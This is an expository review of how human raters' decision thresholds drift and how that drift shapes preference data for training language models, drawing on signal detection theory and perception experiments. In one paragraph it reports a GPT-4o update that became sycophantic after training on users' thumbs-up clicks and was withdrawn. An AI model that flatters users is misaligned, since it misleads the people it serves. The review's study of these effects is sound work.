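# Drifting decision thresholds among human raters and the preference data they produce

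## Rater thresholds and the preference data they enter

Developers of language models pay people to judge what the models write. These raters pick the better of two responses, score a response on a scale, or mark it as acceptable or harmful, and the developers use these judgments, called preference data, to train and evaluate further models. Most of these labels depend on the rater's threshold, which is how good or harmful a response must seem before the rater labels it that way. Psychologists call this threshold the criterion, and researchers who study exam marking call it severity. Threshold drift is a change in one rater's threshold over time or across items while the items' true quality stays the same. Most of the evidence about drift comes from perception experiments and from professions such as radiology, and there is little direct evidence from preference datasets.

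A rating record might show that a chatbot's answer was approved at nine in the morning and an equally good one was rejected at four in the afternoon. The rater may have become stricter, or fatigue may have made it harder to tell good answers from poor ones. Both answers may have been so close to the borderline that either label was a matter of chance. If the record holds only labels and times, the afternoon label may also have come from a different, stricter rater. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and signal detection theory provides the terms for telling them apart.

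### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes how people tell two kinds of item apart when the evidence is uncertain. It began in studies of perception, where a listener reported whether a tone (the signal) had sounded or there was only noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in recognition memory, lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection. When a rater approves or rejects responses, the good responses are the signals and the poor ones are the noise.

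According to the theory, each item produces a value on an internal scale, which here is the rater's impression of how good the response is. The rater approves the response if the value lies above the threshold and rejects it otherwise. Stanislaw and Todorov compare this to a psychologist who diagnoses an attention disorder whenever a checklist score reaches 10, though unlike a checklist score, the impression of quality is visible only to the rater. Some good responses look better than others, and the same response can strike the same person differently as their attention varies. Good responses therefore produce a bell-shaped distribution of values, and poor responses produce another centered on lower values. Where the two distributions overlap, no threshold can avoid every error.

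Approving a good response is a hit, and approving a poor one is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of good responses that the rater approves, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of poor ones. A lower threshold raises both rates and a higher threshold lowers both. Only a better ability to tell the two kinds apart can raise H while lowering F. Two measures separate these influences:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

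c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the rater cannot tell good from poor. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centres. It is positive when the rater leans towards rejection and negative when the rater leans towards approval.

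Suppose a rater has a d′ of 1.5 and starts the day with c = 0. By the afternoon, c has risen to 0.5. The table compares this change with one in which c stays at zero and d′ falls. Good and poor responses are equally common throughout.

| Situation | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms | Positive labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Afternoon, higher threshold | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 11% | 35% | 75% |
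| Afternoon, lower sensitivity | 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The higher threshold cuts the share of positive labels from 50% to 35%, although the rater tells good responses from poor ones as well as before. An ordinary accuracy check would barely detect the change, because the share of correct labels falls by only about two percentage points. The drop is small because the stricter rater rejects more good responses but also accepts fewer poor ones.

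The share of positive labels changes more, but it also depends on the proportion of good responses in the sequence (the base rate). If the threshold stayed at c = 0 and the base rate dropped from 50% to 23%, the share of positive labels would fall to the same 35%. Someone who tracks only this share can't tell a stricter rater from a worse batch of responses.

The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide, which may not be true. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only under these conditions. Otherwise, d′ changes with the threshold even if the overlap between the distributions stays constant. Researchers can test this assumption with ratings on several levels, but not with approve/reject labels, because each boundary between levels supplies its own pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

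A second way to picture a threshold drops the two categories and lets quality vary continuously. The psychometric function plots the probability of a positive label against the quality of the item, and usually has the shape of a stretched S. In a simple version,

P(approve) = Φ((q − t)/s)

where q is the quality of the response, t is the threshold, s is the amount of random variation in the rater's impression, and Φ is the inverse of z, turning standard deviations back into proportions. Raising t slides the whole curve sideways and leaves its steepness alone. Raising s flattens it.

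With s = 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 cuts the chance of approval from 50% to 31% for a response exactly at the old threshold, but only from 99% to 98% for an excellent response at q = 2.5. Drift of this size therefore mainly affects middling responses.

Observers can produce such a sideways shift on purpose. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes a visual alignment task in which people who answered "up" whenever they were unsure shifted their curve without changing its slope. Inferring a changed criterion from a shift is less secure. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (Witthoft, Sha and colleagues, 2018) examines why a neutral face looks sad after a long look at a happy one. The exposure could change how the face looks, the criterion for calling it sad, or both. Choices alone cannot distinguish these possibilities,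 so the analysis also needed response times. Similarly, after a rater reads several excellent responses, the next one may look worse or the rater's standard for approval may have risen, and either change would produce the same label.

### Other reasons why labels change

A project can mistake stable differences between raters for drift. Suppose one rater works mornings with a threshold of 0 and another works afternoons with a threshold of 0.5. The project's approval rate falls from 50% to 35% every day after lunch, though neither rater has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently, and that researchers later traced part of the disagreement to different thresholds. Comparing each rater's labels only with that rater's earlier ones keeps these stable differences from being mistaken for drift.

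Loss of sensitivity is harder to rule out. Suppose a project slips reference items (items with a known or previously recorded label) into the queue, all of them good responses, and approval of them falls from 77% to 60%. Both afternoon rows of the table fit that result. Only poor reference items would tell them apart, because false alarms fall to 11% if the threshold has risen and climb to 40% if sensitivity has dropped. The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. Industrial inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a moving threshold.

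Raters can also be inconsistent without any drift. A rater with a fixed threshold who sees two responses exactly on the borderline will give them different labels half the time. The sequence in the opening example, approval followed by rejection, has a probability of 25% if the threshold stays fixed and 35% if it rises by 0.5 between the two judgements. A single pair of contradictory labels is therefore very weak evidence of drift, and establishing drift requires many judgements that show a pattern over time.

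What separates drift from noise is persistence. A threshold that jumps to a new, unrelated position for every item adds random variation, and labels alone cannot distinguish it from variation in the impressions. A drifting threshold carries over from one item to the next. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, represent this with a first-order autoregressive process:

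cₜ = a·cₜ₋₁ + random step

If a is 0, the threshold for each item doesn't depend on earlier thresholds. When a is close to 1, the threshold drifts slowly and can stay high or low for many items in a row.

The usual analysis assumes a fixed criterion, and Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated what happens when that assumption fails. They generated five datasets, each with 50 artificial observers making 5,000 decisions. With a fixed criterion, the standard formula gave a sensitivity (d′) of 1.09. With a fluctuating criterion, it gave lower estimates, although the observers' true sensitivity was the same, and the psychometric function looked flatter than it really was. The estimate of the average criterion was still correct. The fluctuations also made observers seem to repeat their previous answers, although no answer in the simulation influenced the next.

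Unmodelled drift can therefore look like poor discrimination or a tendency to repeat responses. How much it distorts the results depends on how far the threshold moves. Pooling the morning and the stricter afternoon from the table gives a d′ of 1.45 instead of 1.5, a loss that few projects would notice. These calculations cover only how drift affects the measurements, and data are needed to establish how far human raters actually drift.

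### Collection formats and their thresholds

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating preference data as ground truth, because raters judge under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and two reasonable people may disagree. The question's format determines which thresholds those judgements involve.

In the most common format, which psychologists call a forced choice, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and has to choose one. Stanislaw and Todorov hold that this involves no criterion, because the rater only compares two impressions and picks the larger. A rater who is tired and hard to please may find both responses mediocre and still choose the one they would have chosen otherwise. But the argument holds only if the rater does not favour either position in advance. A rater who leans towards the response on the left in effect requires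 the one on the right to be better by some margin. That margin is a threshold on the scale of differences, and it can drift.

The standard statistical description of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a number r, its reward, and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

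Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. The formula has no term for the rater or the time of day.

Many projects let raters declare a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that ties occur frequently when people compare chatbots, which the basic Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. An extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 adds a tie threshold, α, for how large a difference must seem before a rater prefers one response:

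P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B − α)

The same formula with A and B exchanged gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the result as two cut-points symmetric about zero. When α is about 1.1, a rater calls two equally good responses a tie half the time. If the rater becomes more reluctant to commit and α rises to about 1.6, the share of ties rises to two-thirds.

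The position of the tie threshold matters because developers often discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the makers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar responses. Chen and colleagues also tested the practice in translation and summarisation. Adding near-tied pairs to the training data made standard direct preference optimization perform worse, but two variants that explicitly model ties could use the same pairs without that loss. Chen and colleagues used automatic scores to select the near-ties, so the experiment did not involve human tie thresholds. Where human raters declare the ties and developers drop them, however, the tie threshold determines which comparisons reach the training data.

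In a graded comparison, a rater judges which response is better and by how much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used six grades, "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, with no option for a tie. Of the five boundaries between these grades, one lies at zero, where the preference switches from one response to the other, and the other four separate the strengths of preference. A rater's boundary between "slightly better" and "better" can move while the rater keeps choosing the same winners.

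Aggregation removes some of that movement from this dataset, but not all of it. Three to five people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts that agreed most, averaged them and rounded. Verdicts of 1, 1 and 2 average 1.33, which rounds to 1, "slightly better". If one rater's threshold shifts and a 1 becomes a 2, the average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, "better". Pairs whose average rounds to zero are not used in reward-model training. Raters could also declare neither response valid, a judgement against an absolute standard, and one such verdict removed the pair.

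In the same dataset, annotators managed by the vendor Scale AI mostly called one response clearly better, while those who worked on the multilingual portion through another vendor, Translated, gave more hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, explicitly or implicitly, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses. Because the two groups judged different items, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the difference comes from the raters' thresholds or the material. The comparison also provides no evidence about whether individual raters changed over time.

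Some datasets have raters score each response separately instead of comparing responses. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated individual responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A five-point scale has four thresholds between adjacent scores, and a rater who scores five attributes may hold a separate set for each. If all four thresholds move up together, the rater gives lower scores overall. If only the lowest and highest move outward, extreme scores become rare and the average may hardly change. The *HelpSteer* annotators had written criteria for every level of every attribute, along with worked examples. Such instructions give raters a reference besides their own memory, though they may not fully prevent drift.

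An approve/reject label is the simplest case. The rater judges one response against one threshold and gives one of two answers, as in the yes/no task of signal detection theory. Harm labels have the same structure, but the positive answer is "harmful", so a strict rater has a low threshold for flagging rather than a high threshold for approval. If the flagging threshold rises, more harmful material gets through.

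### From labels to a trained model

Preference data usually enter late in the making of a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls the standard approach, they fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons and use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The reward model is itself typically a language model, with an output that gives each response a single score. For every pair in the data, training adjusts the scores to reduce

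−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

This loss is the Bradley–Terry model turned into a training objective. It is large when the reward model scores the rejected response higher, and it shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and proves that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The absolute level of the scores therefore has no meaning, which is one reason the harm from drift depends on the label format.

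During reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. The reward model stands in for the raters, who never see most of these responses. Any patterns it learned from their labels, including traces of a drifting threshold, can affect the scores it gives.

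Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Chen and colleagues extended, applies the Bradley–Terry objective to the language model itself. Other methods do not need pairs of responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. It computes a reward r for each response from how much more likely the model has become to write it, and compares r with a baseline z that represents the model's typical output. Training raises σ(r − z) for desirable responses and σ(z − r) for undesirable ones. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) trains a classifier to separate thumbs-up from thumbs-down responses and uses the classifier's raw output as the reward.

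In these methods the rater's threshold determines the direction of the training signal. If a rater approves a borderline response in the morning and rejects an equally good one in the afternoon, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that *KTO* matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, so the method works even when the label counts are very unequal. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) shows that separate weights for approved and rejected responses can offset such an imbalance. Neither finding covers drift, which changes what the labels mean as well as how many of each there are.

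Companies do train on labels of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. The problem was what users tend to approve, and OpenAI reports nothing about shifting thresholds. But the clicks came from ordinary users, each with a private standard for when an answer deserves a thumbs-down.

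## Laboratory experiments on base rates and feedback

Suppose developers improve a model, and harmful answers fall from half of a rater's queue one month to a tenth the next. To make as few mistakes as possible, the rater should now demand stronger evidence before calling an answer harmful. In laboratory experiments, people sometimes move their thresholds in this direction and sometimes in the opposite one. The direction depends largely on accuracy feedback, which means telling a person after a judgement whether it was correct.

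### The ideal threshold

Experimenters call the category that people look for the target, and p is its base rate. Take an item whose value on the internal scale is x, counted from the midpoint between the centres of the two distributions. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, such a value is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. Multiplying that figure by the odds before looking, p/(1 − p), gives the odds that this particular item is a target. When a miss and a false alarm cost the same, an ideal observer answers "target" whenever the odds exceed 1, which happens when x lies above

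c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

At a base rate of 50%, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is at the midpoint. For an observer with a d′ of 1.5, c* moves to about 1.46 when the base rate falls to 10%. The ideal observer then misses 76% of the targets, so a high miss rate does not prove carelessness. This observer is right about 91% of the time, only slightly more often than someone who always answers "no", who is right 90% of the time.

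Because sensitivity is in the denominator, a more sensitive observer should shift the threshold less. With a d′ of 2.5, the same fall in the base rate raises c* only to 0.88. Unequal costs also affect c*, adding the logarithm of the ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost to the numerator. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the two logarithms cancel at a base rate of 10% and the threshold should stay at zero.

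The formula also assumes that each item in fact belongs to one category and that the observer is unsure which, as when a screener judges whether a suitcase contains a knife. The rarity of other blue dots or rude jokes is no evidence about whether a plainly visible colour counts as blue or a joke is rude enough to count as offensive. Someone who means to apply a fixed standard to such questions should therefore keep the same threshold. Raters of model outputs make both kinds of judgement, for instance when they check a date and when they decide whether a tone is acceptable.

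### The low-prevalence effect

People who search for rare targets become less willing to report one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of luggage. In Wolfe's illustration of the result, reported by the Boston radio station WBUR (2011), a typical observer misses about four of 20 bags with weapons when they are among 40 bags in total, and eight or nine when they are among 1,000. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a similar baggage task in which cutting the base rate from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

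*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that false alarms fall along with hits. This suggests that observers miss more because their threshold has risen, not because their sensitivity has dropped. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, also attribute most of the change in the 2007 experiments to the threshold.

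*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between a base rate of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. The criterion c was 1.80 standard deviations higher at the low base rate (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a shift towards answering "no target". Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The shift was larger when the two base rates were further apart. The average shift may be too high, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data. The direction is much more certain, as Caruso and colleagues expect a new study to find a shift of between 0.10 and 3.50 in the same direction.

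Unlike a single judgement, search also requires an observer who has found nothing to decide when to stop looking, and people stop sooner when targets are rare. A rater who checks a long answer for one factual error faces a similar decision, though none of these experiments used such material.

Professional experience does not appear to stop base rates from shifting people's decisions. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, showed participants 100 pairs of a face and an identity card and set the share of fakes at 10%, 50% or 90%. Participants accepted a larger proportion of the fakes when fakes were rare and rejected a larger proportion of the genuine cards when those were rare. The 24 participants with at least a year of professional experience in checking cards followed the same pattern as the 54 without it. With so few professionals across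 nine combinations of base rate and feedback, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one raised detection. That remedy inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also raised false alarms.

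### Prevalence-induced concept change

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) brought the opposite movement to wide attention in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In their first study, Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue. They pressed one key for "blue" and another for "not blue", and received no feedback. For half the students, dots from the blue half of the range made up 50% of the sequence throughout. For the others, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, fell in steps over the next 150 and stayed at 6% after that.

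Levari and colleagues plotted the percentage of "blue" answers against the colour of the dot for the first 200 and the last 200 answers. In the stable group, the two curves were almost identical. In the other group, the curves differed in the middle of the colour range, where the later curve had shifted towards purple, so students now called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

Six further studies varied the procedure. The coefficients below come from regression models of the individual answers. They measure how much the two groups differed in the way the relation between item and answer changed over the trials. A positive coefficient indicates a widening concept. The coefficients cannot be converted into a distance that the threshold moved, and only those from the same study are properly comparable.

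| Study | Participants | Question | Base rate | Variation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Is the dot blue? | 50% to 6% | None | 12.5 |
| 2 | 39 | Is the dot blue? | 50% to 6% | Told that blue dots would become rarer | 21.7 |
| 3 | 91 | Is the dot blue? | 50% to 6% | No instruction | 22.0 |
| 3 | | | | Told to stay consistent | 27.8 |
| 3 | | | | Told to stay consistent, with a bonus | 15.3 |
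| 4 | 37 | Is the dot blue? | 50% to 6% | Gradual fall | 15.9 |
| 4 | | | | Abrupt fall | 15.3 |
| 5 | 22 | Is the dot blue? | 6% to 50% | Rising base rate | −8.1 |
| 6 | 48 | Is the person a threat? | 50% to 6% | Computer-generated faces | 4.8 |
| 7 | 84 | Should the study go ahead? | 33% to 4% | Written research proposals | 5.1 |

In the third study, a $10 bonus for each of the five most consistent participants cut the coefficient by about 30% compared with the group that received no instruction, but the shift remained. Simply asking people to answer the same way as before produced a larger coefficient than giving no instruction. Instructions and bonuses of this size therefore seem to offer weak protection, at least against this kind of shift.

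Levari and colleagues' seventh study is the closest to approve/reject labelling. They wrote short proposals for experiments on people and had 361 online raters score how acceptable each one was. Students then read 240 of the proposals and pressed "approve" or "reject" for each. For one group, clearly unethical proposals, such as asking people to lick frozen faeces, fell from a third of the first 96 trials to about 4% of the last 72. By the end, these students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching as if it were a remedy for it.

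Levari and colleagues did not compute d′ and c, because they held that no answer is objectively correct when people judge whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable. One also cannot tell from the answers alone whether purple dots came to look bluer or participants lowered their standard for "blue", as with the sad-looking faces studied by Witthoft and colleagues.

A later experiment repeated the design with text. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 German students whether each of 240 statements about a person described part of a mental illness. When clear cases fell from 33% to 4%, students widened the concept slightly. The interaction between group and trial number had an odds ratio of 1.66 (1 would mean no difference; p = 0.02). The experiment had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size,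 so the finding needs replication.

### Accuracy feedback as the moderator

Lyu and colleagues, whose team included both Wolfe and Levari, suspected that feedback explained why the two findings differed. They recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and analysed data from 51. Each person judged 600 dots with a feedback message after every answer and 600 without feedback. In both conditions, 50% of the dots were blue for the first 200 trials, and then the share dropped to 10% without warning.

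With feedback, people called fewer dots blue after the drop. Without it, they called more dots blue. Sensitivity stayed largely the same in both conditions while c moved up in one and down in the other. In an earlier pilot, the upward shift had an effect size of 1.2 standard deviations and the downward shift one of 0.6, so the movement without feedback was about half as strong. (To calculate d′ and c, Lyu and colleagues simply counted the bluer half of the range as blue.)

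Their explanation starts from the observation that people know roughly how often they have answered "target" but can keep track of their errors only if they receive feedback. The table applies this to an observer with a d′ of 1.5, giving misses and false alarms as shares of all items.

| Base rate | Threshold c | "Target" answers | Misses | False alarms | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 11% | 11% | 77% |
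| 10% | 0 | 28% | 2% | 20% | 77% |
| 10% | 1.46, for the fewest errors | 4% | 8% | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | −0.63, for as many "target" answers as before | 50% | 1% | 41% | 58% |

If the threshold stays at zero while the base rate falls, nine errors in ten are false alarms. Someone who receives feedback will notice this and become more reluctant to say "target". Someone without feedback notices only that "target" answers have dropped from 50% to 28%, and may conclude that they have become too strict and start accepting weaker cases. Fully restoring the old rate of "target" answers would mean flagging 45% of the non-targets. Real observers stop well short of both extremes.

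A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result with feedback. Without feedback, people lowered their threshold only if they did the part without feedback first. Those who had just finished the part with feedback kept their higher threshold.

When the base rate was low and people received feedback, they answered "not blue" to some of the bluest dots, and they answered slightly faster. A moderate threshold shift should barely affect such clear cases, so some of the extra misses probably came from haste. Feedback also made people agree more with one another, because everyone learned the experimenters' line for blue instead of drawing their own.

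### Limits of the explanation

Because coloured dots are far simpler than anything a professional judges, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) used photographs of white blood cells in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Some were blast cells, whose presence in the blood often indicates leukaemia. The study tested 25 briefly trained novices and 21 laboratory professionals, mostly medical technologists. Participants judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without, and within each set the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% after 120 images.

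With feedback, both groups raised their thresholds when blast cells became rarer, but without it, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Among participants who began without feedback, c went from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals. Both changes were in the direction of concept change but small enough to be due to chance. The professionals' c was already 0.37 before they received any feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that they brought this cautious threshold from workplaces where blast cells are rare.

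The professionals also moved less than the novices when they had feedback. The paper's regression estimates imply that c rose by about 0.26 for the professionals and 0.59 for the novices. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that experience may have steadied the professionals, but the professionals' higher sensitivity may be a simpler explanation. Their d′ was about 1.6 and the novices' about 0.6, and the ideal formula gives a much smaller shift at the higher d′. By this rough calculation, both groups made between a quarter and a third of the ideal adjustment.

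In visual search, feedback changes the size of the shift but not its direction. Caruso and colleagues found that thresholds rose about 0.97 standard deviations more with feedback after every trial than with no feedback, though the confidence interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). They did not find that people without feedback lowered their thresholds. One likely reason is that search targets are often unmistakable once found. Someone looking for a T among Ls can tell without feedback that most displays contain none.

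Observers can also learn the base rate without feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite an earlier blood-cell experiment in which the experimenters stated the base rate before each block and gave no feedback, and observers still raised their thresholds when blast cells were rare. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the downward shift is robust only when observers have no feedback, no knowledge of the base rate and no clear standard for what counts as a target. Of three face-matching experiments without feedback, one found a downward shift, one found a small downward shift and one found none. The warned students in Levari's second study knew that blue dots would become rarer, so they seem to be an exception. But they knew only the direction of the change and had no figure, and a base rate helps little in judging the colour of a dot.

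Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the downward shift is a general feature of human judgement. Their main evidence comes from studies of body size, which they say found the shift for women's bodies but not for men's. They take this as a sign that social expectations determine where the shift occurs. The exception for men may be narrower than they describe because, judging by its title, the study they cite on men found a shift for muscular bodies but not for thin ones.

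Albrecht and Spektor also discuss a rival to the idea that people track their own answers. Range-frequency theory holds that people judge an item by its position between the extremes they have seen and by its rank among the other items. A dot in the exact middle of the colour range is bluer than 50% of the dots in a balanced sequence. When only 6% of dots come from the blue half, the same dot is bluer than 94% of them, so people may start to call it blue. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 experiment by Levari that widened the range of the rare category as its members became fewer. The ambiguous items then kept their relative position, and the shift shrank or disappeared. This result is hard to explain if people track their own answers, since they would still have noticed themselves giving fewer "target" answers.

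Albrecht and Spektor also ran a simulation, training a small neural network on labelled sequences in which one category became rare. The network shifted towards the common category and identified only 61% of the rare items in an unbalanced test. They argue that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce concept change. But training on correct labels resembles judging with feedback, and people given feedback also shift towards the common category, so the result is weak evidence about people who never learn the right answers.

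### Carry-over from one block to the next

A threshold learned with feedback can persist after the conditions that produced it have changed. In the blood-cell experiment, novices who began with feedback finished that part at a base rate of 20% blast cells. They then judged 120 images without feedback, half of which showed blast cells. Their c was 0.89 at the start of this part and still 0.91 in the last 60 images. At their level of sensitivity, a threshold that high means missing roughly 70% of the blast cells.

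In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) studied this carry-over on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for cash prizes. Over six days, 803 people, many of them medical students, gave more than 300,000 judgements on whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 images, of which either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and came with or without feedback. Wolfe compared 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks.

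When people received feedback, a block in which melanomas were rare raised their thresholds in the next block, and a block in which melanomas were frequent lowered them. These effects were small to moderate, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had no reliable influence on the blocks that followed. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it did not appear to fade with the time between blocks, although most gaps were shorter than a day. Wolfe compares the effect to education because people had learned something and kept it.

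Within the blocks, the pattern matched that of the blood-cell study. With feedback, people set clearly higher thresholds when melanomas were rare. Without feedback, the average c was 0.34 at the high base rate and 0.31 at the low one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eighty images may have been too few for a slow drift to develop, since Levari's students judged several hundred dots after the base rate had fallen.

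### Which condition resembles annotation

None of these experiments involved judgements of model outputs, so applying their results to preference data is an inference. Annotators usually receive no accuracy feedback, or receive it only on reference items. Many of their questions, such as whether an answer is helpful enough, have no clear standard outside the instructions, and annotators seldom know what share of the items in their queue is good. In all three respects, they are more like the students who judged research proposals than the volunteers who were told after every suitcase whether they were right.

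If the comparison holds, raters should apply a label more readily as the items that deserve it become rarer. As a model improves and gives fewer harmful answers, they would start flagging milder ones. Raters who approve or reject answers would reject them for smaller faults as bad answers became rarer, so the approval rate would understate the improvement. The studies with medical images suggest that the shift could be slight, since c changed by between +0.02 and −0.13 without feedback. For a rater with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold at zero, the largest of those changes would raise the false-alarm rate only from 23% to 27%. The two experiments with written material found significant shifts, but reported them in units that do not allow the same calculation.

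Reference items make the prediction less certain. Feedback on a few items in a long queue is partial feedback, and Lyu and colleagues note that its effects are unknown. Summaries at the end of each block had no detectable effect in the meta-analysis, but all six estimates came from a single publication. Qualification rounds with full feedback may matter more. If Wolfe's result carries over to text, the mix of good and bad answers in such a round could set the threshold a rater starts the real work with, so the mix of reference items is a design decision.

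## Laboratory experiments on fatigue and preceding items

A rater's threshold can also move while the mix of good and bad items stays the same. Psychologists have found such movement after people work at one task for a long time and after they judge an unusually strong or weak item. Seeing a number beforehand can pull a judgement towards that number. In each case, researchers dispute how much of the change in people's answers comes from the threshold.

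### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published the results in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, it skipped a step, and the observer had to report it.

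Observers missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy dropped by about 10% early on, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. A 30-minute break restored performance completely. A telephone message urging observers to try harder also improved it sharply, but telling them in advance to be on high alert at a particular time had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth also found that accuracy feedback could reduce or abolish the decline.

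Psychologists call the decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth measured it by the share of targets detected. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) stress in *Beyond detection rate* that this share falls if either the threshold rises or sensitivity drops. Researchers disagreed for decades about which was responsible.

### The dispute over sensitivity

Two studies from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became stricter but kept their sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using versions of the clock in which the hand paused, found that sensitivity (d′) fell. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory and mostly agreed with Broadbent and Gregory. Thresholds consistently became stricter, which often explained the whole decrement. Where sensitivity did fall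 significantly, it fell by about 20%.

Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity (d′) declines only when items come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, people heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute and listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than the usual one. Only the second task requires a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, the usual sign of a rising threshold, but d′ declined only in the loudness task at the faster pace.

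In 1995 Judi See and colleagues challenged this narrow view with a meta-analysis of 42 studies and 138 experimental conditions. They divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of each task by a measure of its statistical error. The result averaged 0.71, and sensitivity declined in the great majority of conditions, including many with slow items or no remembered standard. They concluded that observers' ability to discriminate declines somewhat in a wide range of tasks.

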